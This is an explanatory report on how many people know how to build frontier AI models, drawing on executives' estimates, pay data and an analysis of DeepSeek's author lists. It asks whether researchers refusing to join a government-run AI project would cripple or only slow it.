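# How concentrated frontier AI expertise is, and whether refusals could stop a national project

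## What is frontier AI expertise, and why would a national project need it?

Frontier AI expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. Most people who have this expertise work for a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Nobody has an exact count of these people, and the best-known public estimates come from executives.

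The scarcity of people with frontier AI expertise would matter to a government that wanted to build frontier models itself. Since 2024, several American authors and one official commission have predicted or proposed a national project, meaning a government-run or government-controlled effort to build frontier AI, with at least part of the work classified. Governments have long experience acquiring machines, land and electricity, but expertise is harder to acquire because much of it is held by people who can decline the job. A refusal is a researcher's decision not to work on a national project, whether by turning down an offer or by resigning from a company that the government has taken over.

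### How companies build a frontier model

In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), engineer and podcaster Shawn Wang named three ingredients: data, the processors called GPUs, and talented people to operate them. The difficulty is in the choices made during development, which companies guard closely. One of the more detailed public accounts is Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, written by a practitioner at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, who also drew on off-the-record talks with leaders at frontier companies.

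Staff first collect data such as text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, buy or generate what is missing, and decide how much of each kind to use. No formula gives the best mixture, so someone has to judge how much code to include relative to prose, or how harshly to filter. A mistake may not show until the company has used a lot of computing time. Interconnects rates this unglamorous work as often the most valuable of all.

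The architecture is the design of the neural network: how many layers it has, how information passes between them, and whether the whole network or only part of it works on each piece of input. Published papers describe many promising designs. Experience helps people guess which of them will still work well in a network a hundred times larger, and which will run badly on the chips the company has.

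Researchers test such guesses cheaply by training small models first. They then extrapolate to larger models using scaling laws, curves that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. According to Interconnects, the working rule is to use the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. Finding that size also takes judgement, because results from a very small model can be misleading and a large one uses up too much of the budget.

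Pretraining follows. In this long first stage of training, the model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. Companies make only a few of these big runs a year, so each improvement has to wait for a run, and somebody has to decide which ones to include. Interconnects describes a bottleneck that hiring does not relieve, because teams that gather data or write tests can grow easily but the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data seemingly cannot. Some leaders also gamble on "yolo runs", large runs that combine many changes without testing each one separately, and the ability to manage them is a coveted skill. During a run, chips fail and the model's measured error sometimes jumps. The staff on duty must then decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier saved copy, while thousands of expensive processors are tied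 up.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful one. Staff train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Staff need experience to choose which skills to train, in what order, and how to reward them without weakening others.

Public numbers exist for one mid-sized project, Ai2's Tülu 3, which post-trained Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 models. According to Interconnects, the project ran from mid-July to November 21, 2024, had more than 20 authors, and used 100 to 600 GPUs at a time. The team evaluated about 1,000 model versions, including a few competitors' models. It ran roughly 80% of its experiments on the smallest of three model sizes, where a run took less than a day, and only a handful on the largest. The hard part was keeping everyone on a single goal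 for months, and success depended heavily on the technical leads' decisions. Tülu 3 was never a frontier model, so these figures are a lower bound for a frontier company.

Developers have to evaluate a model at every stage. The Tülu 3 team guided its work with about ten tests, whereas frontier companies use hundreds, and Interconnects reports that nobody has firm best practices for interpreting so many scores at once. A team that fixates on one test can block progress everywhere else. A project needs someone who can tell which gains are real and when a model is good enough to release.

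All of this depends on computing infrastructure, which includes the data centres and the software that keeps many thousands of chips working in step. This infrastructure has become more demanding since models began to write out long chains of reasoning, because long outputs consume memory. Alessio Fanelli, Wang's co-host, told Schneider and Hauser that a company needs algorithm experts, systems engineers and people who can run the hardware, and that an employee with a unique idea may lack everything else needed to use it. This expertise belongs to teams at least as much as to individuals, which makes it harder to count the people who "know how to build" a frontier model.

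### Papers, company records and people

How much a government would lose through refusals depends on where the know-how is. Some of it is public, in papers, textbooks, open-source code and downloadable models, and a small team can do a lot with it. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply Tülu-style methods, but that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The least is public about the methods that matter most. Wang remarked in 2024 that outsiders knew less and less about the big companies' methods because the companies had stopped sharing them.

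A larger part sits in a company's own code and records. These include the training software, data sets, logs of trial runs, internal memos, test results, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished model. The logs also cover failed runs, which helps a newcomer avoid repeating them. Secrecy keeps all this from rivals, but a government that took over the company would have it even if every researcher resigned.

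The rest is tacit know-how, the skill that people gain through practice and that nobody has fully written down. An engineer may recognise from the shape of an error curve that a training run is in trouble, or remember why the team dropped an idea that looks attractive in the files. Interconnects considers it in many ways inevitable that the best employees hold so much of this know-how, and thinks it worthwhile for a company to reduce its dependence on them. People who resign take their know-how with them, and Wang noted that California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so staff carry it from one company to the next. This movement also prevents any single company from having a monopoly on it.

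Schneider and Hauser's interview includes a thought experiment close to the case of a takeover, in which a foreign state steals the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and reads all of the company's emails for a few months. Wang thought the state would still be unable to keep up. Weights need matching code, which a thief can reconstruct only sometimes, and running a very large cluster takes hard-won expertise that may be specific to one company's set-up. Fanelli compared the thief to the Soviet chip industry at Zelenograd, which could copy a Western product but found it hard to copy the process behind it, and so soon fell behind again.

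A government that took over a company would be in a much better position than the thief, because it would have the matching code, a running cluster, and probably some of the staff. Most of Wang's worry would no longer apply, but Fanelli's would. A model starts to become outdated as soon as it is finished, and building the next one requires people who can carry out the process. Both men were well-informed outsiders giving an opinion in 2024, and neither could measure how long a company would take to recover from losing its researchers.

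### Proposals for a national project

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government AI project for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wide audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He released a book-length manuscript, "Situational Awareness", on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024).

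Its fourth chapter, *The Project*, is more a prediction than a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expects that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. His main reasons are that private companies cannot keep foreign spies out, and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful technology. He does not think the project has to be literal nationalization. It might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture that the companies merge into more or less voluntarily.

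In the passage most relevant to refusals, Aschenbrenner describes a core team of "a few hundred researchers" moving to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He treats joining as a duty, and the chapter has no plan for what to do if many refuse. A footnote suggests one reason for his confidence, which is that he supposes AI will already have automated most of the companies' employees by the time superintelligence arrives. If so, refusals would matter only before that automation happens.

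The other proposal comes from an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) sets the goal of racing to AGI and acquiring it, and defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to have the defense secretary assign AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest of the priority ratings that oblige suppliers to fill a defence order ahead of others. Neither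 measure covers recruiting or retaining researchers.

The strongest legal tool in the discussion, the Defense Production Act, also gives the government power over firms and supplies but does not stop employees from quitting. The act lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use it to centralize development. By taking up the necessary computing power, the government could in effect prevent frontier training anywhere else without owning any companies.

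Gibbons (2026) disputes the premise, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *America's Superintelligence Project* takes the idea of a national project seriously but warns that setting one up and securing it would not be easy.

### Has any government started one?

No government has publicly started a national project to build frontier AI as of December 2026. The evidence is clearest for the United States. A classified programme could exist in the United States or China.

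President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI in science. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the order invokes the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, while the mission has 26. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and its partners have committed more than $800 million in support, including computing power and access to their models. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as collaborators, but they continue to build their models themselves.

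On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its first formal meeting, on October 15, opened a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a report on AI risk and a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents, neither of which involves training a model.

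Public ownership has also come up. In June, Trump spoke of making the companies partners with the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, treated this as a step towards partial government ownership. By October, Trump was saying that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Owning shares would not in itself put the government in charge of research. Nationalization had yet to happen when Ackerman (2026) called for it at the end of that month in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

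### Crippled or slowed

Suppose a government took over frontier AI development and a few hundred researchers refused to take part. The project would be "crippled" if it could not produce a frontier model for years, or at all, and "slowed" if it produced one later than it would have with them. A six-month delay would clearly be a slowdown, and a four-year delay would cripple the project. For delays of a year or two, the answer depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If the project takes two years to match today's best model and rivals have built better ones by then, it has not produced a frontier model.

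A national project also has to be judged by whether it can build the next model. A government that seized a frontier company would own a frontier model on the first day, and a small remaining staff could probably keep improving it for a while through post-training. Refusals would start to hinder the project when it had to plan and carry out a new pretraining run.

The effect of a few hundred refusals depends on how many people have the necessary expertise. Aschenbrenner puts the entire core team at a few hundred people. If he is right, and those are the people who refuse, the project would be left with the company's records, its machines and any remaining staff who could get a security clearance. If several thousand people could do the same work, the project might be able to replace those who refused by hiring.

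## How many people are said to know how to build a frontier model?

Most public estimates put the number of people who know how to build a frontier model below 1,000 worldwide. A few speakers give lower figures, of 150 or a couple of hundred, for the people who could lead the work. The highest figure, hundreds of thousands, is for people with the ability to build a frontier model, most of whom have never tried. All the numbers come from interviews and press reports, mostly from late 2024 and 2025.

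### Who gave which figure

In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), Naveen Rao agreed when the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. Rao was vice-president of AI at Databricks, a data company that also trained its own models, and he helped recruit its researchers. He said that the supply of people who build and manage infrastructure was growing, but that finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

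The engineer Stephen Pimentel's essay in The Blaze, *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, quotes Rao giving a lower figure, that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the deep expertise to train cutting-edge models. Pimentel doesn't say when or where Rao said this, so Rao may have changed his mind or meant a narrower group.

David Luan gave the most detailed estimate in August 2025, when he ran Amazon's AGI research lab. He had led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then led Google's work on large language models. He told Heath (2025), in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that the number depended on "how generous or tight you want to be". He thought there were "probably sub 150" people who understand the training of a frontier model as a whole and whom he would trust with "a giant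 dollar amount of compute". About 500 more would be "extremely valuable contributors" to a project that already had enough of the 150. He estimated the whole pool at "probably less than a thousand people".

Journalists have published similar numbers without naming their sources. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) cited an estimate from several industry insiders that "fewer than 1,000 individuals worldwide" were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Two months later, eight sources told Reuters that there were "a few dozen to around a thousand" elite researchers whose work could determine whether a model succeeds or fails. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, wrote that "about 2,000 people worldwide" can push the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research. Lazarus gives no source for the figure, and "advanced AI research"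 could include many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the outlier. In August 2025 a CNBC interviewer asked him how small the group of highly paid researchers was and what they knew that others did not. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports his reply that companies were betting on a few remaining algorithmic ideas and a "medium-sized handful of people who can figure them out". He thought, however, that companies could find "many thousands" of such people, and that tens or even hundreds of thousands worldwide were probably capable of the work. He was talking about people who could discover the ideas that lead to superintelligence, whether or not they had ever trained a large model.

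The most recent and smallest figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Press reports in June 2026 quoted him as saying that a dozen or a couple of dozen researchers are enough for a breakthrough; Çıtak (2026), for example, wrote of "breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". His claim in the interview transcript, No Priors' *Biohub* (2026), was more modest. A host asked how Biohub, the biology non-profit that Zuckerberg founded with Priscilla Chan, could compete with commercial companies for AI scientists. Zuckerberg answered that Biohub did not need hundreds or thousands of them, because "you can really make progress" with "a dozen or a couple dozen people". He was describing the size of one team, and he had said earlier in the interview that biology models are smaller than language models because less data exists to train them on. His remark is therefore weak evidence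 about frontier models and no evidence about how many qualified people exist worldwide.

### Leaders, contributors and people who could learn

Estimates of how many people in the world know how to build a frontier model range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, mainly because the speakers had different groups in mind. Most of these groups are nested. The people who could lead a frontier training run are a small part of those who could contribute to one, who are in turn a small part of those who could learn to.

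| Group | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Could lead a frontier training run | fewer than 150 | Luan, to Heath |
| Could lead a run, or possibly a wider group | "a couple hundred" | Rao, in The Blaze |
| Could lead a run or contribute a great deal to one | fewer than 1,000 | Luan, to Heath; Rao, to The Verge; insiders, to Fortune |
| Could push language models and other AI research forward | about 2,000 | Lazarus, with no source named |
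| Could do the work if a company found them | many thousands | Altman, in Ma |
| Have the underlying ability | tens or hundreds of thousands | Altman, in Ma |

The table omits Zuckerberg's figure because it is a team size, but it can serve as a rough check on Luan's. Rao named seven companies that competed with Databricks for researchers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. If Luan's 150 leaders all worked at those seven, each company would have an average of about 21, close to Zuckerberg's couple of dozen. This shows only that the two guesses are compatible, and including Chinese companies would lower the average.

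Luan also explained why the group of leaders stays small. In ordinary software, he said, one engineer can make the save button work while another handles cloud storage, without interfering with each other. A frontier model is a single product, "one giant bag of weights", so a choice in pretraining can unexpectedly affect colleagues' work on reinforcement learning or on making the model run fast. Coordination therefore gets harder very quickly as people are added. Luan compared the work to a sports team, which would rather have ten of the best players than a hundred average ones. He expected the field to grow but the number of people with "a seat at the table" on the best-funded projects to remain somewhat capped.

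If he is right, experience is scarce partly because only a few people get to make the main decisions in each large run. Someone with the talent to lead a run may never get to do so. Luan's estimate of 150 and Altman's of tens of thousands could then both be true.

Rao's comparison with LeBron James suggests a different cause, a shortage of native ability. He thought there were "just not very many humans who are capable of that", whereas Altman thought there were many and that companies were chasing "a few shiny names". Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, put more weight on training. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the best people need strong software engineering and mathematics, must apply both on thousands of chips at once, and "have trained for years to have this mastery". She added that the work takes some artistry, and agreed that the talent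 pool was limited.

For a national project, the most important disagreement among the estimates is whether leading a training run takes a rare gift or mostly experience. If it takes a rare gift, the project could find few substitutes for leaders who refused, however long it searched. If it mostly takes experience, many people could replace them eventually, and the delay would depend on how quickly they could learn.

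Some of the numbers also conflict for no clear reason. Rao's two figures differ by a factor of about five, although the descriptions of the people he was counting are nearly the same. The 2,000 that Lazarus reports is at least twice Luan's total. Altman's group may only partly overlap with the others, since a person who can discover a new algorithm may be unable to run a large cluster. A government would mainly need people who had trained a frontier model before if it only wanted to repeat the current generation, but it would also need people who can discover new algorithms if it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

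### Reasons to distrust the estimates

None of the speakers cited a count of people who can build a frontier model. Axios' *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* (2018) reported that the startup Diffbot had found more than 720,000 people with AI skills worldwide, but hardly any of them could have built the leading models of the time. The number depends heavily on the definition, so anyone counting people who can build a frontier model would have to decide who qualifies. Some companies' technical reports mark leads and core contributors in their author lists, but these labels do not show whether a person could lead a whole training run.

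The four reports of about 1,000 people could also come from only one or two guesses. Alex Heath interviewed both Rao, for his newsletter, and Luan. He proposed the figure to Rao, who gave a one-word answer. Luan gave figures of 150 and 500 before Heath, who appears to have been the first to say "less than a thousand", suggested that number and Luan agreed. The insiders who spoke to Fortune and Reuters may have made their own estimates or repeated a number that was going around Silicon Valley.

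All of the named speakers had something to gain from their answers. Rao and Luan, who gave the low estimates, were both hiring and explaining high pay. Rao gave his interview in the week that Databricks announced a $10 billion funding round, most of which was to buy vested stock from employees, and Luan had just defended the industry's spending on talent. Altman, who gave the high estimate, was losing staff to Meta, so he had a reason to play down the importance of a few stars. In late 2023 he had done the opposite, writing admiringly on Twitter of "10,000x engineer/researchers", people 10,000 times as effective as an average colleague. These motives don't make the figures wrong, and Luan had led such work at two companies and probably knew many of the people he was counting.

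Rao's interview also contains evidence against extreme scarcity. He said that Meta had started years after OpenAI and Anthropic and had "basically caught up", and that xAI had caught up extremely fast. He attributed this to models having almost stopped improving, which later progress has disproved. A simpler explanation is that enough experienced people were willing to change jobs that late entrants could hire a team. However, a national project facing hundreds of refusals could not recruit from the whole market as those companies did.

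### What high pay shows

Luan called the price of experienced researchers "totally rational", given how few of them there are. In May 2025 Reuters reported that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at large technology companies averaged $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity. According to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025), Meta offered Andrew Tulloch a package that summer worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. More typical offers were in the tens of millions, mostly in stock.

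Pay at this level is good evidence that companies want more of these people than they can find, but much weaker evidence that the work would stop without them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and its best candidate would save 3% of that while the next-best would save 2%. The difference is worth $100 million a year, so the company could sensibly pay the best candidate up to that much more. If it hired the next-best candidate instead, its computing would cost about 1% more. At a company that spends $1 billion a year, the same difference in skill would be worth only $10 million.

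Pay can therefore rise with computing budgets even if skill does not become rarer. Altman made this connection when he told CNBC that the high pay had to be seen against "how much we're spending on compute". Rao gave the example of a GPU programmer from Nervana, one of his earlier companies, who later moved to OpenAI. Every answer from OpenAI's models ran through his code. Rao said that at that scale, a company can conclude that one person has saved it $4 billion.

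The history of salaries fits this reading. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, and the highest pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017. By 2025, offers in the tens of millions of dollars were at least 20 times the 2017 figure. Many people moved into AI from other fields over this period, so the number of skilled people must have grown, but since pay still rose, demand must have grown faster.

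Rivalry raises pay further, because a company that hires a leading researcher also takes that person away from a competitor and may pay extra for it. Google had just rehired Rao's example of someone irreplaceable, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In July 2026 Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Such a move can be worth a lot of money to the two companies, but it doesn't change the number of experts in the world. A government that controlled all the frontier companies in its country would have no reason to bid against itself for people, so the market price overstates what it would lose with each refusal. Salaries are little help in estimating the loss if hundreds of people refused at once, because the next-best candidates might be among them.

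### How long a newcomer needs

Luan found it "really counterintuitive" that so few people know how to build a frontier model when it takes so little time to become one of them. He said some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. This was possible, he explained, because AI research is still shallow in places, so a newcomer who asks four or five questions will reach a problem that nobody has solved, and can become the world's expert on it by working on little else. He added that people from physics or quantitative finance, and even students who had only done undergraduate research, could make a large difference very quickly.

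Luan's figure describes people who succeeded, and he did not say how many others started at the same time and never reached the frontier. Expertise in one narrow problem also falls short of the broad judgement he expected of his 150. Most importantly for a national project, he attached the condition that newcomers should work alongside a few people who have already learned the lessons of earlier training runs. Three or four years would be too optimistic if refusals removed most of those people, but even a few dozen who stayed could teach the rest.

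OpenAI's residency shows how a company does this. According to Lazarus, the programme takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience and employs them as full employees for six months, at a rate of $210,000 a year. It requires no degree, but its standard in mathematics and programming is the same as for regular staff. Nearly every resident who does well gets a permanent offer, and as of July 2025 everyone with an offer had accepted. Six months is evidently enough to turn some talented outsiders into useful contributors, but the residency's record does not show that they could lead a training run. At its current size, the programme would also need about five years to take in as many people as there are in Luan's leading group.

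Learning without experienced colleagues can be expensive. Databricks released a model called DBRX in 2024 and said that it had cost $10 million to train. Two years later, in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi*, its chief executive said that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. By his account, downtime and beginners' mistakes used up most of the remaining $16 million, so a team with some expertise spent about five times what the successful run cost. A government could afford that ratio more easily than a startup could, but failed runs also cause delays that more money can't fully make up.

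Many people already have part of the three to four years of training that Luan described, so few projects would have to start with complete beginners and accept such a serious delay. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew many mathematicians, physicists and engineers into the field, and by December 2026 the earliest of them have about four years of experience. If Luan was right about the training time, the pool of contributors is probably larger now than when he estimated it. The number of leaders may have grown much less, since it also depends on how many people get the chance to run a large training project.

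## How many people inside a frontier company are essential to its models?

By a rough estimate, each frontier company depends on 30 to 130 people to build its models. The lower number comes from DeepSeek, where 31 people have contributed to all seven of its main papers since the start of 2024. The upper number is an extrapolation from DeepSeek to Anthropic, a much larger company. Both numbers are far below the companies' total staff, many of whom sell the models, support customers or build products.

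A person is essential if the next model would be noticeably late without them because nobody left could do their job. This depends on their colleagues as much as on their own skill. A company with three people who can choose the mixture of data for a large training run can lose any two of them and carry on, but a single refusal would delay a company that has only one. Redundancy is the number of people at a company who can fill the same essential role. Companies don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it from staff numbers, job advertisements and the author lists of technical papers.

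### Total staff and research staff

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. That is more than five times the roughly 1,000 people worldwide who, according to insiders, know how to build a frontier model. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reported that in late 2023 Anthropic had 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI had 770. Anthropic has grown almost eighteenfold in under three years.

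Headcounts are hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database on AI companies, takes its staff numbers from company statements and press reports and tries to count only full-time, permanent employees. For Google, it counts the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes many support staff, but DeepMind's may leave out people who do the same jobs for it from elsewhere in Google. The totals for DeepMind and Meta's AI division can also miss people who work on AI in other parts of their parent companies. Companies also differ in what they outsource. In March 2026 xAI was advertising 27 jobs in preparing human data, work that its rivals mostly give to contractors or advertise less openly.

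Those 27 jobs come from *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a survey of careers pages. Research made up only 12% of the open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both companies was "go-to-market", which covers selling the models and helping customers use them. It made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its total, so the company had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

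If researchers make up the same share of Anthropic's staff as of its job openings, the company has about 640 of them. This estimate is crude because, as Denain and Hutcheson warn, openings differ from existing staff, and one advertisement for a research engineer may produce ten hires or none. The true number could well be higher, because sales jobs have only recently become so prominent in Anthropic's hiring. The research category may also leave out many of the engineers who keep the training clusters running.

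Even among researchers, many do not work on the next model. Interconnects recommends that companies separate long-term research from the language modelling teams, which plan only one or two models ahead, so that urgent work does not crowd out the research. It also says that companies that regularly release leading models tend to keep their core modelling teams small as the rest of the company grows. If this is right, most of the people Anthropic added as it grew eighteenfold are not essential to its models.

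Many employees joined Anthropic for its safety mission, and the company warns investors in its S-1 that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel it is not living up to its values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and possible nationalization among the risks. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence about how many employees would leave. It also does not include an estimate of how many people Anthropic could not replace.

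Anthropic also writes in the filing that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". This makes headcount look even less informative. A company whose models do more of the routine work could lose many employees with little effect on its output, while the few who choose what the models work on would matter more. The statement is too general to show how far this has gone at Anthropic.

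Legal control of Anthropic is probably more concentrated than its expertise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A government that took over the company could transfer that authority to someone else in a day, but it could not transfer the co-founders' technical knowledge that way.

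### Who appears on DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek is easier to study from outside because it names the people who contributed to its models and sometimes gives their roles. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, examined the five main papers that the company released between January 2024 and February 2025. Of 223 contributors, 31 worked on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston call them the Key Team. Another 50 worked on four papers, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one.

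If the whole 31-person Key Team had resigned in early 2025, DeepSeek could still have turned to 114 other people who had contributed to three or four papers. Some of them labelled data or handled legal compliance, and even the researchers among them may never have made a major decision. But they had been at the company while it built several models in a row, experience that a newcomer lacks.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published a follow-up by the same two researchers, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. It adds the papers on two later models, V3.2 from December 2025 and V4 from April 2026.

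| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Contributors | 223 | 356 |
| Contributors to every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Whole recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 of 201 (55.2%) | 145 of 271 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation, past or present | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, all contributors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | 1,200 |

The count stayed at 31, and nobody can appear on all seven papers without having appeared on the first five, so these must be the same 31 people unless Johnston and Zegart corrected their earlier list. In that case, DeepSeek credited every member of the Key Team on V4, fifteen months after its R1 model made the company world-famous and its staff an obvious target for recruiters. Over the same period, at least 133 new names joined the pool of people who have contributed to a DeepSeek model, enlarging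 it by more than half while the Key Team stayed the same.

DeepSeek's own labels give a second way to measure the core. The paper on V3, the general-purpose model that R1 was built on, lists 197 contributors: 148 under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation, 17 under business and compliance, and two under two headings each. Nearly all of the Key Team are listed only under research and engineering, and they make up about a fifth of the technical staff on that model.

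For R1, DeepSeek used different labels and marked 18 of 194 people as "core contributors", a title that refers to work on one particular model. An earlier paper had given the same title to four of 39 people: Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. All four were core contributors again on R1, and all four belong to the Key Team. Combining the Key Team, which is based on long service, with the R1 core contributors, whom the company chose itself, puts DeepSeek's core at the time of R1 at between 31 people, if the other 14 core contributors were all in the Key Team, and 45, if none of them were.

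*DeepSeek Before V4*, an online profile of the company, puts its staff at about 200, with a hundred or more in research. If so, the 197 names on the V3 paper include nearly everyone DeepSeek employed, and being listed there is weak evidence of a person's importance. A staff of 200 is also well below the 356 people who have contributed over the years. Unless the company grew sharply just before V4, well over a hundred contributors must have left by then or been interns or outside partners. DeepSeek still released two more major models, which suggests that it could replace its less central contributors, although nobody outside the company knows how much losing them hurt its work.

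### Where DeepSeek's people trained

Johnston and Zegart mainly wanted to know whether China still needs American universities to train its AI researchers. They looked up each contributor in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, and traced the institutions named on their publications. In the 2026 update, slightly more than half of the contributors with known affiliations had never had one outside China. Ten of the 31 Key Team members are in this group, a smaller share than in the whole pool. The people who have worked on every model seem to have more foreign experience than their colleagues, or at least longer publication records in which it can appear.

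The Hoover Institution reports that 70.3% of contributors who had moved between countries were back in China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with an American affiliation had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and three of those nine still had an American affiliation. By 2026 the number who had stayed that long had risen to 13, and Johnston and Zegart report that the length of a stay did not predict whether someone returned. Thirteen people are too few to support that conclusion, because a fairly strong effect could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

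A more serious weakness of the affiliation data is that OpenAlex, which assembles its author profiles largely by software, can merge several people who share a name. The 2025 study contains signs that this happened often. Its average contributor had published 61 works, which is a lot for a company whose researchers, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*, were mostly born around 2000. The study lists some contributors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital, Intel in Britain or the drug company Otsuka, and lists one only as "B. Zhang". It also counts a Wenfeng Liang, which is the name of DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although the founder is not known to have worked in America.

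Such errors mostly add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably above 53.5%. Gaps in the catalogue have the opposite effect, because it doesn't record a year abroad that led to no publication. Merged profiles may also help explain why the 80 people with an American affiliation appear to be the most accomplished in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. If a young engineer in Hangzhou shared a name with an established American professor, a merged profile would credit the engineer with the professor's affiliation and citations. The count of 31 isn't affected by these profile errors, because it is based only on the names that DeepSeek itself printed.

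### What citations and author lists miss

Zegart and Johnston also used citations to challenge the common story that DeepSeek had succeeded with young unknowns. They compared DeepSeek's contributors with the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1, the safety and testing document released with that model. The OpenAI group averaged 4,403 citations, against just over 1,000 for DeepSeek's contributors. These averages mostly reflect a few heavily cited people, so medians are a better guide. The median was 338 citations for the OpenAI group, 249 for DeepSeek's contributors, and 501 for the Key Team.

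From this Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors had stronger academic records than their counterparts at OpenAI. But they compare DeepSeek's 31 longest-serving contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. A fair test would use OpenAI's core group, whose median citation count might be far above 338. Across the two full lists, OpenAI's authors are slightly ahead on citations and slightly behind on the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. The median h-index was 6 at OpenAI and 7 at DeepSeek. Both gaps are too small to show much about which company had the better researchers.

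Citations would be a poor guide to skill at training models even with perfect data. Every co-author of a paper receives all of its citations, so a person who labelled data for V3 gains as many from that paper as the person who designed the network. Citations can also rise much faster than skill. The median for DeepSeek's whole pool rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, and the Hoover Institution attributes part of the rise to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 work. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, but the original paper gives 501, so the size of that group's increase is uncertain. Citations can understate skill too, since an engineer who keeps thousands of chips running at a secretive company may be close to irreplaceable and have almost no citations.

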